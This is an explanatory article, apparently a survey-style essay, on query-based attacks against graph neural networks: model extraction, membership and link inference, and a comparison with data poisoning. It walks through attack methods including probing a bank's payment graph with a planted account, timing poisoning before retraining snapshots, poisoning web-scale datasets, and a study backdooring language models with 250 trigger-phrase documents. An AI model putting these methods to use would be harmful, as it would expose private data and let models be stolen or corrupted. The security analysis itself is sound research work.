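# Exploratory Attacks on Graph Neural Networks: Learning from a Deployed Model's Answers

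## How graph neural networks work and what a deployed one returns

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data about things and the connections between them, such as bank accounts and the payments that join them. In an exploratory attack, an outsider sends inputs to the model, without altering it, and learns from its answers. With enough answers, they may be able to copy the model, find out who was in its training data, or find inputs that it gets wrong. The harm depends on what the model is used for. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GraphIP-Bench* that a copy of a fraud-detection GNN exposes the decision boundaries that a fraudster has to get past. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe an online service for classifying brain diseases in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, where an attacker could work out which patients were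 in the training data.

The target model is the model under attack, a query is an input sent to it, and a response is what it returns. Most of the research assumes black-box access, meaning the attacker sees inputs and outputs but not the model's parameters or architecture.

### Graphs, features and edges

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a bank's payment records, each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts if money has moved between them. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describe that node alone, such as the account's age, its balance and how many payments it made last week. An adjacency matrix records the edges. It is a square table with one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. In a graph of three accounts where A has paid B and B has paid C, the rows for A, B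 and C are 0 1 0, 1 0 1 and 0 1 0.

Molecules fit the same description, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In *Message-passing neural networks for high-throughput polymer screening* (2018), an atom's type depends on its element, its number of bonds and whether it is in an aromatic ring, while bonds can be single, double, triple or aromatic. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues trained GNNs on about 134,000 small organic molecules to predict 13 properties of each. Without a trained model, chemists get these properties from a simulation that takes around an hour for one of the larger molecules in the set, which is partly why such a model is worth money.

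The bank asks about individual nodes in one very large graph, while the chemist has many small graphs and asks about each one as a whole.

### How neighbours enter the answer

A GNN works in layers. It starts from the features, and each layer replaces every node's vector with a new one, computed from the node's old vector and those of its neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer *k* for a node *v* like this:

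$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of *v*'s neighbours, $h_v^{(0)}$ is *v*'s feature vector and $h_v^{(k)}$ is its vector after *k* layers. AGGREGATE reduces the neighbours' vectors to a single vector. Neighbours have no natural order, so the result should not depend on the order in which they are processed. COMBINE then merges that vector with the node's own. The final vector that the model uses to represent a node is called the node's embedding.

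The path A–B–C is small enough to work through by hand. Each node starts with one feature, which is 0 for A, 6 for B and 12 for C. Each layer replaces a node's number with the mean of its own number and its neighbours'. This is an aggregator from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) without its trainable parts.

| Node | Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
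|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (0 + 6) / 2 = 3 | (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5 |
| B | 6 | (0 + 6 + 12) / 3 = 6 | (3 + 6 + 9) / 3 = 6 |
| C | 12 | (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 | (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5 |

In terms of the original features, A's final number is 5/12 of A's feature plus 5/12 of B's plus 1/6 of C's, so C affects A's result although no edge joins them. Raising C's feature from 12 to 24 raises A's result from 4.5 to 6.5. Deleting the edge between B and C, which does not touch A, lowers A's result from 4.5 to 3. Adding a fourth node D, connected only to C, does not change A's result, whatever D's feature is, because D's feature reaches C in the first layer and B in the second, and would need a third layer to reach A.

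In general, a model with *k* layers computes its answer about a node from the node's *k*-hop subgraph, which is the node, all nodes within *k* edges of it, and the edges among them. Models usually have two layers. In *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (2021) say this is because a few steps already reach a large part of most real networks. In one of the benchmark graphs that Zhao and colleagues use, a network of computer products that people buy together, a node has 36.8 neighbours on average, so a typical 2-hop subgraph could hold over a thousand nodes before allowing for overlaps.

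A real layer also multiplies the aggregated vector by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights, which affect how much C influences A but not how far away a node can be and still influence A.

Four architectures turn up again and again in the attack literature, and the main difference between them is how they aggregate:

- GCN, the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, adds up the vectors of a node and its neighbours after scaling each by the number of edges at both ends.
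- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton and colleagues, draws a fixed-size sample of neighbours and applies an aggregator such as a mean or a maximum.
- GAT, from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, takes a weighted sum in which the model learns how much weight each neighbour deserves.
- GIN, from Xu and colleagues, adds the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, so that two identical neighbours give a different result from one.

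The worked example omits a small side effect of GCN's scaling. Attaching D to C changes C's number of edges, and therefore C's weight in B's sum, so the result for A changes slightly even though D's features still do not reach A.

### What the model predicts

Once a GNN has an embedding for every node, it turns the embeddings into a prediction. Dai and colleagues sort the common tasks by what the prediction is about. In a node-level task, a classifier uses one node's embedding to predict its class, such as whether an account is fraudulent. In a link-level task, a small network takes the embeddings of two nodes and scores how likely an edge is to join them. Social media services recommend friends this way. In a graph-level task, the model pools all the node embeddings into one vector, often by summing or averaging, and then predicts something about the whole graph, such as a property of a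 drug molecule.

### Transductive and inductive training

Kipf and Welling tested GCN on Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers in seven subject classes, with citations as edges. During training, the model had every paper's features and all the citations, but the labels of only 140 papers. It learned to label the other papers in the same fixed graph, which is called transductive training.

Inductive training prepares a model for nodes and graphs that were not in its training data. One standard benchmark, which Veličković and colleagues describe, has 24 graphs of protein interactions in different human tissues. The model trains on 20 of them, two are used for tuning, and two are withheld until testing. According to *LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021), inductive training is needed when a single graph keeps growing, as social networks do, or when the owner wants to apply a model trained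 on one graph to similar graphs.

"Transductive" and "inductive" describe how a model was trained and deployed, and only loosely which architecture it uses. *Node Masking* (2020) trains the same architectures both ways, giving them the entire graph in the transductive runs and only the training nodes and the edges among them in the inductive runs. GCN began as a transductive method. *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) notes that it can also work inductively, but warns that what it learns may depend heavily on the structure of the training graph.

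The difference matters to an attacker because only an inductive model can answer about a graph that the user supplies. A transductive model amounts to a list of answers, one for each node of its training graph, so it has no answer for a new node. This is literally true of some older embedding methods, where training produces a separate vector for each node and no way to compute a vector for a new one. Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, observe that the owner of a transductive model has to retrain it whenever new nodes arrive. An inductive model is a rule that can also be applied to new nodes and graphs. "Average your number with your neighbours' numbers" works as well on a path X–Y–Z as it did on A–B–C, and so does a trained layer, because it applies one set of weights to every node.

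Hamilton and colleagues note that the rule needs features of the same form as those it was trained on. For example, a model trained on account balances and ages cannot process the features of a carbon atom. Graph foundation models try to loosen this restriction. According to *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), they work with graphs and text across domains, whereas a conventional GNN works with a single graph.

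### Three ways of meeting a deployed model

In some services the user submits a subgraph. Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker sends the features and edges of the subgraph around each node of interest and gets a response about that node. The target model has to be inductive, and the user controls the whole input, including how much of the neighbourhood to include. Using this freedom, He and colleagues query a node once by itself, joined only to itself, and once with its 2-hop subgraph, and the model may give different answers. In the worked example, A by itself keeps the value 0 through both layers, while A together with B and C comes out at 4.5.

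In other setups, the user only names a node, and the server looks it up in a private graph. *ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this setting for a transductive model. The user picks a node from a fixed graph held by the service and gets back its predicted label. In ATOM's version, the user can also see the node's immediate neighbours and their features. Wu and colleagues study an intermediate case based on an international internet company. One subdivision has data on how users behave (node features), another has data on who interacts with whom (edges), and privacy rules forbid copying the edges to the first. The first subdivision therefore sends a list of nodes with their features, and the second adds its private edges, runs the model and returns the predictions.

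Either way, the response depends on data that the user never supplied. Someone who asks such a server about A gets 4.5 if the edge between B and C exists and 3 if it does not. A user who submits their own subgraph doesn't learn about any new edges this way, because they supplied the edges themselves.

Most people, though, see only the consequences of a GNN's output, such as a recommended product or a blocked payment. A customer can buy something or send money, which may add an edge to the company's graph, but cannot submit a graph or choose any node to query. The result they see may depend as much on thresholds, business rules and other models as on the GNN, and they can't easily tell which. The attackers in Shen and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues all receive the model's own output, so the success rates in those papers are weak evidence of what a customer could learn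 when they can only watch payments go through or fail.

### What comes back

Where a service does return the model's output directly, it can return more or less of it. From richest to poorest, the usual possibilities are:

1. An embedding. Shen and colleagues tested vectors of 64, 128 and 256 numbers per node. Customers want embeddings because they can train their own classifiers on top of them.
2. A posterior, the vector of class probabilities, with one number per class. The datasets in the same experiments had between three and eight classes.
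3. A two-dimensional projection, which squeezes the embedding down to a point on a map, usually with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar nodes close together. Services use these for charts. A point means something only in relation to the other points on the same map.
4. A hard label, which is the predicted class and nothing else.

The order of the first three comes from Shen and colleagues, who did not test hard labels. Putting hard labels last is reasonable by information content, since a choice among seven classes carries less than three bits, but the ranking isn't strict. An attacker who wants to know the predicted class would rather have a label than a projection, which has no class names. Explanations do not fit on this scale. A service may return one with its prediction to show what the prediction is based on, and *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) treats them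 as an extra source of information for someone copying the model.

The A–B–C path shows how much information the less detailed responses leave out. Suppose a classifier turns A's final number *h*, its embedding, into a probability of fraud with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(5 − *h*)), and labels the account fraudulent when the probability exceeds one half. With the edge between B and C, the embedding is 4.5 and the probability is 0.38. Without the edge, they are 3 and 0.12. The label is "legitimate" both times, so a user who gets only labels cannot tell the two graphs apart. If C's feature rises to 24 with the edge still there, the embedding rises to 6.5, the probability rises to 0.82, and the label changes to "fraudulent".

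## What counts as an exploratory attack

The term "exploratory attack" comes from research on spam filters and intrusion detectors, and predates the first attacks on GNNs by about twelve years. Some researchers have since used it for any attack that does not change the trained model, even if the attacker never queries it, while others use it only for attacks that query the model and learn from the responses.

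### Where the term comes from

The distinction between causative and exploratory attacks goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). The paper's running example is a detector that classifies network traffic as normal or an intrusion. Causative attacks "alter the training process through influence over the training data". Exploratory attacks do not alter training but use other techniques, "such as probing the learner or offline analysis, to discover information".

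The original definition includes offline analysis, which needs no queries, so it covers an attacker who studies a public spam filter and never contacts the filter they want to beat. It also covers attacks with purposes other than discovering information. Barreno and colleagues' examples of exploratory attacks include finding an intrusion that the detector lets through, which is now usually called evasion.

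If a system shows users "Request denied", an attacker can send it many inputs and map out which ones it accepts. The number of inputs needed depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a bank blocks payments above a secret limit, a whole number of pounds between 1 and 1,000. An attacker who knows that there is a single limit can try 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and find the limit in at most ten queries. Without any knowledge of the rule, the attacker may have to try all 1,000 amounts.

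One of the attacks they cite resembles modern model extraction. In a 2004 talk, John Graham-Cumming described training a second spam filter on feedback from the filter under attack, then using the second filter to find words that would get spam past the first. Later papers would call the second filter a surrogate model.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) revised the 2006 scheme, which had two kinds of harm: letting intrusions through, and causing so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The revision added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information, and extended the definition of an exploratory attack to include discovering information about the training data.

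Huang and colleagues describe how such a privacy attack could work against a database that releases only statistics or a trained model. The attacker knows every record except one. For each value the missing record could have, they calculate what the system would return. Then they query the real system and pick the value whose predicted responses best match the real ones. If the system adds enough random noise to its responses, the attack fails because the candidate values are too hard to tell apart.

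The revised definition still doesn't require the attacker to see any responses. The attacker sends inputs to a fixed classifier and can "possibly observe its decisions". One exploratory attack in the same survey targets an intrusion detector that examines short sequences of the requests a program makes to the operating system. The attackers rewrote their programs so that any sequence that would reveal the attack was longer than the detector's window. An attacker who knows the window's length can plan this without sending the detector anything.

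### Later names for the same attacks

As evasion became the most studied kind of exploratory attack, some authors dropped the discovery of information from the definition. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, explains "exploratory" as "exploitation of the classifier".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to standardise the vocabulary in a draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns et al., 2019). The draft uses "exploratory" for all attacks in the testing phase, after training has finished, and divides them into evasion attacks and oracle attacks. In an oracle attack, the attacker submits inputs through a programming interface and uses the outputs to infer something about the model or its training data. Extraction and membership inference are both oracle attacks.

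NIST withdrew that draft in 2023 and replaced it. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates training-time attacks from deployment-time attacks, then describes an attack by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Query access is one of six capabilities; others include control of the training data or of the source code. This is more precise than using one word for both when an attack happens and how it works, but it leaves no single name for attacks that depend on the model's responses.

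Research on graphs uses the older terms, with the same ambiguity. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. It divides attacks into "evasion/exploratory", which target the test data of a fixed model, and "poisoning/causative". This distinction does not depend on whether the attacker queries the model. By default, the paper's attacker knows the whole graph and calculates which edges or features to change.

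Shen and colleagues call an attacker "exploratory" if they query the target model with carefully chosen inputs and use its responses. Their examples are link inference, membership inference and model extraction, all of which obtain information. They treat adversarial examples, inputs designed to produce a wrong answer, as something an attacker can then make with a stolen model.

The two groups even classify the same paper differently. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to choose which edges to change. Zügner and colleagues point out that it does not consider poisoning, yet Shen and colleagues list it among causative attacks. A count of exploratory attacks on GNNs could therefore vary widely depending on whose definition is used.

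| Work | Name for attacks on a fixed model | Does the attacker have to query it? |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory | No, offline analysis also counts |
| Huang and colleagues | Exploratory | No, seeing the decisions is optional |
| Zügner and colleagues | Evasion/exploratory | No |
| Tabassi and colleagues | Exploratory, divided into evasion and oracle | Only in oracle attacks |
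| Shen and colleagues | Exploratory, for attacks that use responses | Yes |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Deployment-time | Only in some, such as black-box evasion |

*Exploratory Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses "exploratory" in an unrelated sense, to describe a search through possible changes to a graph, whether or not the attacker queries a deployed model. The attack adds and removes edges to make a GNN misclassify nodes. Earlier methods pick the edge with the largest gradient, meaning the one where a tiny change would raise the model's error fastest. That gradient can be misleading because an edge is either present or absent and can't change by a tiny amount. The paper's method generates several candidate changes, evaluates them and recombines the good ones.

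### Three conditions

From here on, an attack counts as exploratory if the model's learned parameters stay fixed, the attacker queries the model, and the responses inform what the attacker concludes or does next. The graph the model takes as input may change.

This definition is narrower than the 2006 one because it excludes offline analysis, but broader than the examples in Shen and colleagues because it includes an attacker who uses responses to search for an input that the model gets wrong. The distinction matters in practice because a model's owner can limit the number of queries or return hard labels instead of posteriors. Either measure reduces what an attacker can learn from responses, but doesn't affect an attacker who never queries the model.

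An attack that queries a model is exploratory only if the attacker learns from the responses. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which use queries to interfere with a model's availability. An attacker who floods the model with inputs that take a lot of computation doesn't need to read the answers, so that attack isn't exploratory. It becomes exploratory if the attacker times the responses to find out which inputs are slowest.

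The same applies to evasion. A fraudster who works out a disguise offline and submits it once has carried out an evasion attack, but not an exploratory one. The attack becomes exploratory if the bank blocks the payment and the fraudster uses that result to choose the next disguise. A blocked payment counts as a response, though a poor one because of the thresholds and business rules discussed earlier.

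### Why black-box access is a separate matter

Whether an attack is exploratory depends on what the attacker does, while "black-box" describes how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about the system and "might have query access", so queries are optional. People nevertheless often use "black-box" and "query-based" interchangeably.

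An attack can also be exploratory when the attacker knows everything about the model except the graph behind it. In the A–B–C example, someone who knows the exact averaging rule still has to ask for A's result to find out whether B and C are joined. Barreno and colleagues likewise assumed, as is standard practice in security, that attackers would know the learning algorithm.

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), by Ma, Ding and Mei, studies the opposite combination, black-box access without queries. The attacker sees neither the model's parameters nor its predictions, and can change the features of only a few nodes. To choose them, the attacker relies on the graph alone, which gives a good idea of which nodes have the most influence because a GNN passes information along edges.

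In the averaging model, the weights of the three features in A's final number (5/12, 5/12 and 1/6) are also the chances of ending up at A, B or C after a two-step random walk from A, where each step stays put or moves to a neighbour, with every option equally likely. If we calculate the same fractions for walks from B and C and add up each node's share, we get 31/36 for A, 46/36 for B and 31/36 for C. B therefore has the most influence over the three results, and anyone who can see the edges can calculate this without querying the model.

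Ma and colleagues found that changing the nodes with the highest scores greatly raised the model's loss, its measure of error, but did not greatly increase the number of misclassified nodes. They then used a greedy procedure to correct the score for the diminishing effect of each extra node, which increased misclassification significantly. This black-box evasion attack works on benchmark data without any feedback from the model, so it isn't exploratory.

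### Other hard cases

An attacker can also train a surrogate model without querying the target. Tabassi and colleagues describe "data access" attacks, in which someone obtains some or all of the training data and trains a substitute model on it. One of the attacks in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also trains its surrogate without queries. Such a surrogate may behave much like the target, because models trained on similar data often behave alike. But training it is not an exploratory attack, even if the paper calls it extraction, because the training uses none of the target's responses. Querying the target afterwards to check how closely the surrogate agrees with it would be exploratory.

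A high fidelity score for a surrogate trained with queries doesn't show how much the queries contributed, because a surrogate trained without any might already agree with the target on most inputs. Comparing the two surrogates' fidelity scores shows how much the queries added.

Membership inference is an exploratory attack because the attacker queries the target and uses its response to decide whether a particular node was in the training set. This holds however few queries the attack takes, and even though much of the work happens away from the target. Before querying, the attacker often trains a shadow model on their own data to learn how members of a training set differ from non-members. Shen and colleagues point out that this training involves no contact with the target, whereas a surrogate in model extraction needs the target's guidance throughout.

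With graphs, unlike spam filters, an attacker may be able to change the data behind someone else's answer. Suppose the bank runs a fixed inductive model on its live payment graph. The attacker opens an account D, with feature 0, and sends a payment to B. If B and C are joined, the averaging model returns 3.75 for D. If they aren't, it returns 2.5. The attacker has learned about another customer's payment by asking about their own account. The attack is exploratory because the rule for computing answers has stayed the same.

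The attack is not passive, however, because adding D also lowers the result for A, an uninvolved customer, from 4.5 to 3.75. Zügner and colleagues give such side effects as one reason the old categories suit graphs badly, because changing one node may affect the results for others even when the model is fixed. If the bank later retrains on a graph that includes D, the attack is also causative, because the new account has influenced training.

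A service that retrains on its own query traffic raises this problem on every query. Barreno and colleagues analyse a simple version, a detector that accepts any input within a fixed distance of the average of its training data. It then adds the accepted inputs to that data and retrains. An attacker who wants it to accept some distant input can submit points right at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the goal. Each round of retraining moves the centre a little closer. If the detector starts with *N* ordinary points, moving the centre by *D* times the radius takes at least this many attack points:

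$$M \geq N\left(e^{D} - 1\right)$$

If a detector starts with 100 points, an attacker needs at least 172 attack points to move its centre by one radius, 639 to move it by two and 1,909 to move it by three. These figures assume that the attacker knows the detector's current state and supplies all the new data. Barreno and colleagues classify the attack as causative, although the attacker only submits inputs to a running system.

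Someone who queries such a service only to copy it may also change it unintentionally. It makes sense to apply the test to each version of the model separately. Queries to one version are exploratory as long as it stays fixed, and any effect they have on the next version is causative. Retraining may also hurt the attacker, because earlier responses describe a model that is no longer in use. Huang and colleagues mention retraining as a possible defence for this reason, but warn that attackers can exploit it to strengthen a weak attack over many rounds.

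Transductive models are the most disputed case. Because such a model trains on the same nodes that it later labels, Zügner and colleagues conclude that attacks on its test data are causative. That follows if the attacker changes a node, since the owner then has to retrain the model on the changed graph, but not if the attacker only asks for a node's label, which leaves the graph unchanged.

By the test used here, an attacker who reads labels from a finished transductive GNN is carrying out an exploratory attack, even if the graph being queried was also used to train the model. A causative attack requires influence over the training data, and an attacker who has nodes in that data, or knows about them, can't necessarily change them. Shen and colleagues take a stricter view of earlier extraction attacks on transductive GNNs. They say that querying the training graph assumes access to the target's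 training process, which they call unrealistic. It may well be unrealistic for an attacker to know so much of the training graph, but that doesn't make the attack causative, and Shen and colleagues themselves list one of these earlier attacks as exploratory.

### What the attacker wants

Exploratory attackers may be after information about the model, information about its training data or a wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues class the first two as privacy compromises, because research on attacks against machine learning tends to use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as about the people in its data. For GNNs it helps to separate the two because they harm different people. A copied model mostly harms the company that paid to develop it, while a leaked fact about the training graph, such as whether two people are connected, harms the people it concerns.

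An attacker may want the model to err in either direction. A fraudster wants it to label a fraudulent account as legitimate, while someone else may want it to label a competitor's honest payments as fraudulent so that they are blocked. The 2006 scheme included both goals, since it listed finding inputs that a detector wrongly accepts and finding inputs that it misclassifies in general.

Attackers can pursue the same aims by exploratory or causative means, so an attack's aim doesn't determine which kind it is. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker who controls some of the training examples may be able to make a system reveal information about the others.

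An attacker can have more than one aim. Graham-Cumming's second spam filter was a copy of the model, built to get wrong answers from the original. Attackers can also get wrong answers without making a copy first. Huang and colleagues report algorithms that query a classifier to find an input that it fails to catch and that is close to the one the attacker would prefer to send, without working out the whole decision boundary. The algorithms work on classifiers where one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For linear classifiers, one of these algorithms needs fewer queries than an earlier method that reconstructs the boundary first.

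## Is querying more practical than poisoning?

Many earlier attacks on GNNs require the attacker to change the training data. Shen and colleagues justify studying exploratory attacks by arguing that it is impractical to expect an attacker to interfere with a model during training. In reality, they write, "it is more practical for the attacker to query the target model". They don't compare the resources each kind of attack requires or how often each succeeds, so their claim rests on assumptions about what attackers can access.

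Other researchers have called poisoning more practical or realistic, but they were comparing it with evasion, not with querying. Dai and colleagues describe poisoning attacks as "often more practical for graph mining" because many graph tasks are transductive, so the nodes that the attacker wants the model to misclassify take part in training anyway. *GANI* (2022), which poisons a graph by adding fake nodes, calls poisoning more realistic than evasion, though harder. These comparisons can be right even if querying is easier than both.

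Shen and colleagues' claim needs five premises:

1. Poisoning requires a way to change the training data before the model trains on it.
2. Outsiders rarely have one.
3. Outsiders can send queries to the deployed model.
4. The responses reveal enough, for a number of queries that the attacker can afford.
5. The operator doesn't cut the attacker off first.

### Who can change the training data

Poisoning needs a route into the training data, with one exception. A company that starts from someone else's pretrained model can inherit a fault that an attacker planted in that model, even if nobody tampers with the company's own data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models (continue training them on their own data).

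In the same survey, third parties could not access the training data in 71.6% of cases, and it was public in 6.6%. However, about 42% of the respondents who kept their training data closed took at least some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from there. An attacker may be able to tamper with this public data before the company collects it.

Attackers can often poison a graph without breaking into anything, because the users of many services create the graph themselves. Opening an account adds a node, and sending a payment or accepting a friend request adds an edge. Someone who opens ten accounts with a bank and moves money between them has added to its payment graph. If the bank later retrains its model on that graph, the ten accounts become training data. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) notes that poisoning is particularly relevant for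 models that train continuously on incoming data. Zügner and colleagues point out that spammers already add false information to social networks and that fraudsters often manipulate online reviews.

Adding to a graph is much easier than altering what is there. Dai and colleagues explain that an attacker on a shopping site would have to hack the servers or other people's accounts to change existing nodes, but can add new ones by registering accounts. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that changes to existing edges and features need permission and can easily set off alarms. Early research on graph attacks mostly studied such changes, so its results apply less to an ordinary customer than to someone who has already broken in.

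Even so, a customer doesn't control everything the model learns from. Dai and colleagues mention the NIPA attack, which makes a GNN much less accurate by adding a few labelled fake nodes to the training graph. Someone who opens bank accounts chooses the accounts' edges and some of their features, but the bank's staff decide which accounts to label as fraudulent. Unlabelled fake accounts can still harm the model because their features reach labelled neighbours during training, but the attacker has less control over the result.

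A toy example gives an idea of how many accounts an attacker might need. Suppose a bank labels an account fraudulent if its embedding, a single number here, is above a cut-off. At each retraining, the bank sets the cut-off halfway between the average embedding of its known legitimate accounts, which is 2, and that of its known fraudulent accounts, which is 8. The cut-off is therefore 5, and the attacker wants an account with an embedding of 6 to pass. They open accounts with an embedding of 7 and do nothing illegal with them, so the staff record them as legitimate. If the bank has 10 legitimate accounts on record, seven new ones push the cut-off just above 6. If it has 1,000, the attacker needs 667 new ones.

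In this example the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, so a larger bank is harder to poison. Poisoning papers often assume a large share. Grosse and colleagues cite a survey by Cinà and colleagues, which dealt mostly with images. In 13 of the survey's 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. An outsider with a handful of accounts at a large bank controls a much smaller share.

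### Why poisoning is harder to plan

An attacker who has a way into the data still has to decide what to put there. Dai and colleagues write evasion and poisoning as one problem:

$$\min_{\hat{G}} \sum_{v \in V_T} \ell_{atk}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})_v,\, y_v\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{train}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the graph after the attacker's changes, $V_T$ is the set of nodes under attack, and $y_v$ is the correct label of node *v*. The attack loss $\ell_{atk}$ gets smaller as the model's answer gets worse. In the second part, $\theta^*$ is the set of model parameters that minimises the training loss on a graph $G'$.

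In an evasion attack, $G'$ is the original graph, so the parameters are fixed and the attacker only has to search for a change that produces the wrong answer. In a poisoning attack, $G'$ is the changed graph, so every change the attacker considers leads to a different trained model. To evaluate one extra edge exactly, they would have to retrain the model with it. Attackers usually avoid this by training a surrogate model, finding changes that damage it, and relying on the damage to carry over to the real model. They can't find out whether it did until the owner has retrained, and even then they need some way to see the new model's decisions.

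*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) objects to the poisoning setting for another reason. A neural network can memorise its training labels, so a GNN may reach 100% training accuracy even on a heavily poisoned graph. The owner would see nothing wrong and could hardly defend the model. The paper concludes that studying poisoning widens the gap between research and practice unless researchers can define which changes to a graph would go unnoticed. This is a fair complaint about experimental design, but it doesn't make poisoning any harder. If anything, poisoning is more attractive to an attacker when the training accuracy doesn't reveal it.

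### Poisoning of image and language datasets

Outside graph learning, researchers have worked out in detail how an outsider could get data into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature assumes the attacker can already modify the data. They describe two ways an attacker could gain that ability.

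Their first attack uses expired domain names. Datasets such as LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, are too large or legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainers publish a list of links for users to download the images themselves. Some of the websites on the list no longer exist, and anyone can buy their domain names and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% of any one of the ten datasets they examined.

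The second attack depends on timing. Wikipedia's moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia also publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which developers use as training data. The snapshot process goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach a given page and edit the page just before. The moderators then correct the live page, but the snapshot keeps the false version.

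At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They also proposed low-overhead defences. Maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image so that users can check that they have downloaded the original. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them.

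A small number of poisoned documents can be enough to give a language model a backdoor, which leaves its behavior normal until someone uses a trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

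The timing attack carries over to graphs better than the expired-domain attack, which is no help against a bank that builds its graph from its own records. If the bank copies its payment graph for retraining at midnight on the first of each month, an attacker could send payments between their own accounts at ten to midnight and return the money afterwards. The bank could protect itself much as Wikipedia could, by leaving out the most recent payments until it has checked them.

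The result about 250 documents is harder to apply to graphs. Cora, the citation graph introduced earlier, has only 2,708 nodes, so adding 250 fake ones would enlarge it by about 9%. More importantly, someone who poisons a language model writes both the trigger and the text that should follow it. The graph backdoors that Dai and colleagues describe need the same control, because the attacker relabels the training nodes or graphs that carry the trigger, which a bank customer can't do. Souly and colleagues' result weakens the general idea that larger datasets are safer, but we can't use it to estimate how many fake accounts would corrupt a fraud detector.

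They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. A bank's honest customers constantly supply clean data, which might have a similar effect. But a bank that retrains from scratch on its whole graph will train on the fake accounts each time until someone removes them.

### Who can query the model

Carlini and colleagues' complaint about poisoning research also applies to research on exploratory attacks. Researchers often assume that the attacker can query the model, and they then study what the attacker could do with the responses.

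For AI systems in general, the survey by Grosse and colleagues found that third parties could query the model in 39.5% of cases, about six times the share with public training data. They could both send queries and see the outputs in 32.8% of cases, while another 7.4% of respondents let them submit inputs but not see the outputs. In 25.1% of cases, third parties had no access to the data, model, queries or outputs.

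These figures support Shen and colleagues, but they aren't specific to GNNs, and someone with a social network account counts as having no access to the training data. The survey recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities between April and July 2023, and only 201 of the 271 answered every question.

The evidence for GNNs in particular is much weaker. Shen and colleagues name GROVER, a model trained on molecules, and DGL, a software package for building GNNs, as examples of GNNs that customers can use through a public interface. A company could use either to build a prediction service, but these examples don't show that such a service exists, what customers may submit to it or whether it returns posteriors. Dai and colleagues say that attackers can query models in many settings, such as predicting the properties of drugs. That is plausible, since a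 chemist who wants a prediction has to submit a molecule and receive an answer, but they don't name a service either.

Shen and colleagues also suggest financial fraud detection, recommendation systems, Instagram and Tinder as settings for their attack, but most people in these settings never receive the model's own output. The attack better fits another case they describe, in which a company keeps user data and the relationship graph in separate departments, much like the case in Wu and colleagues' study. But the attacker there is an insider, who may also be able to change the training data.

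### What a query attack needs besides queries

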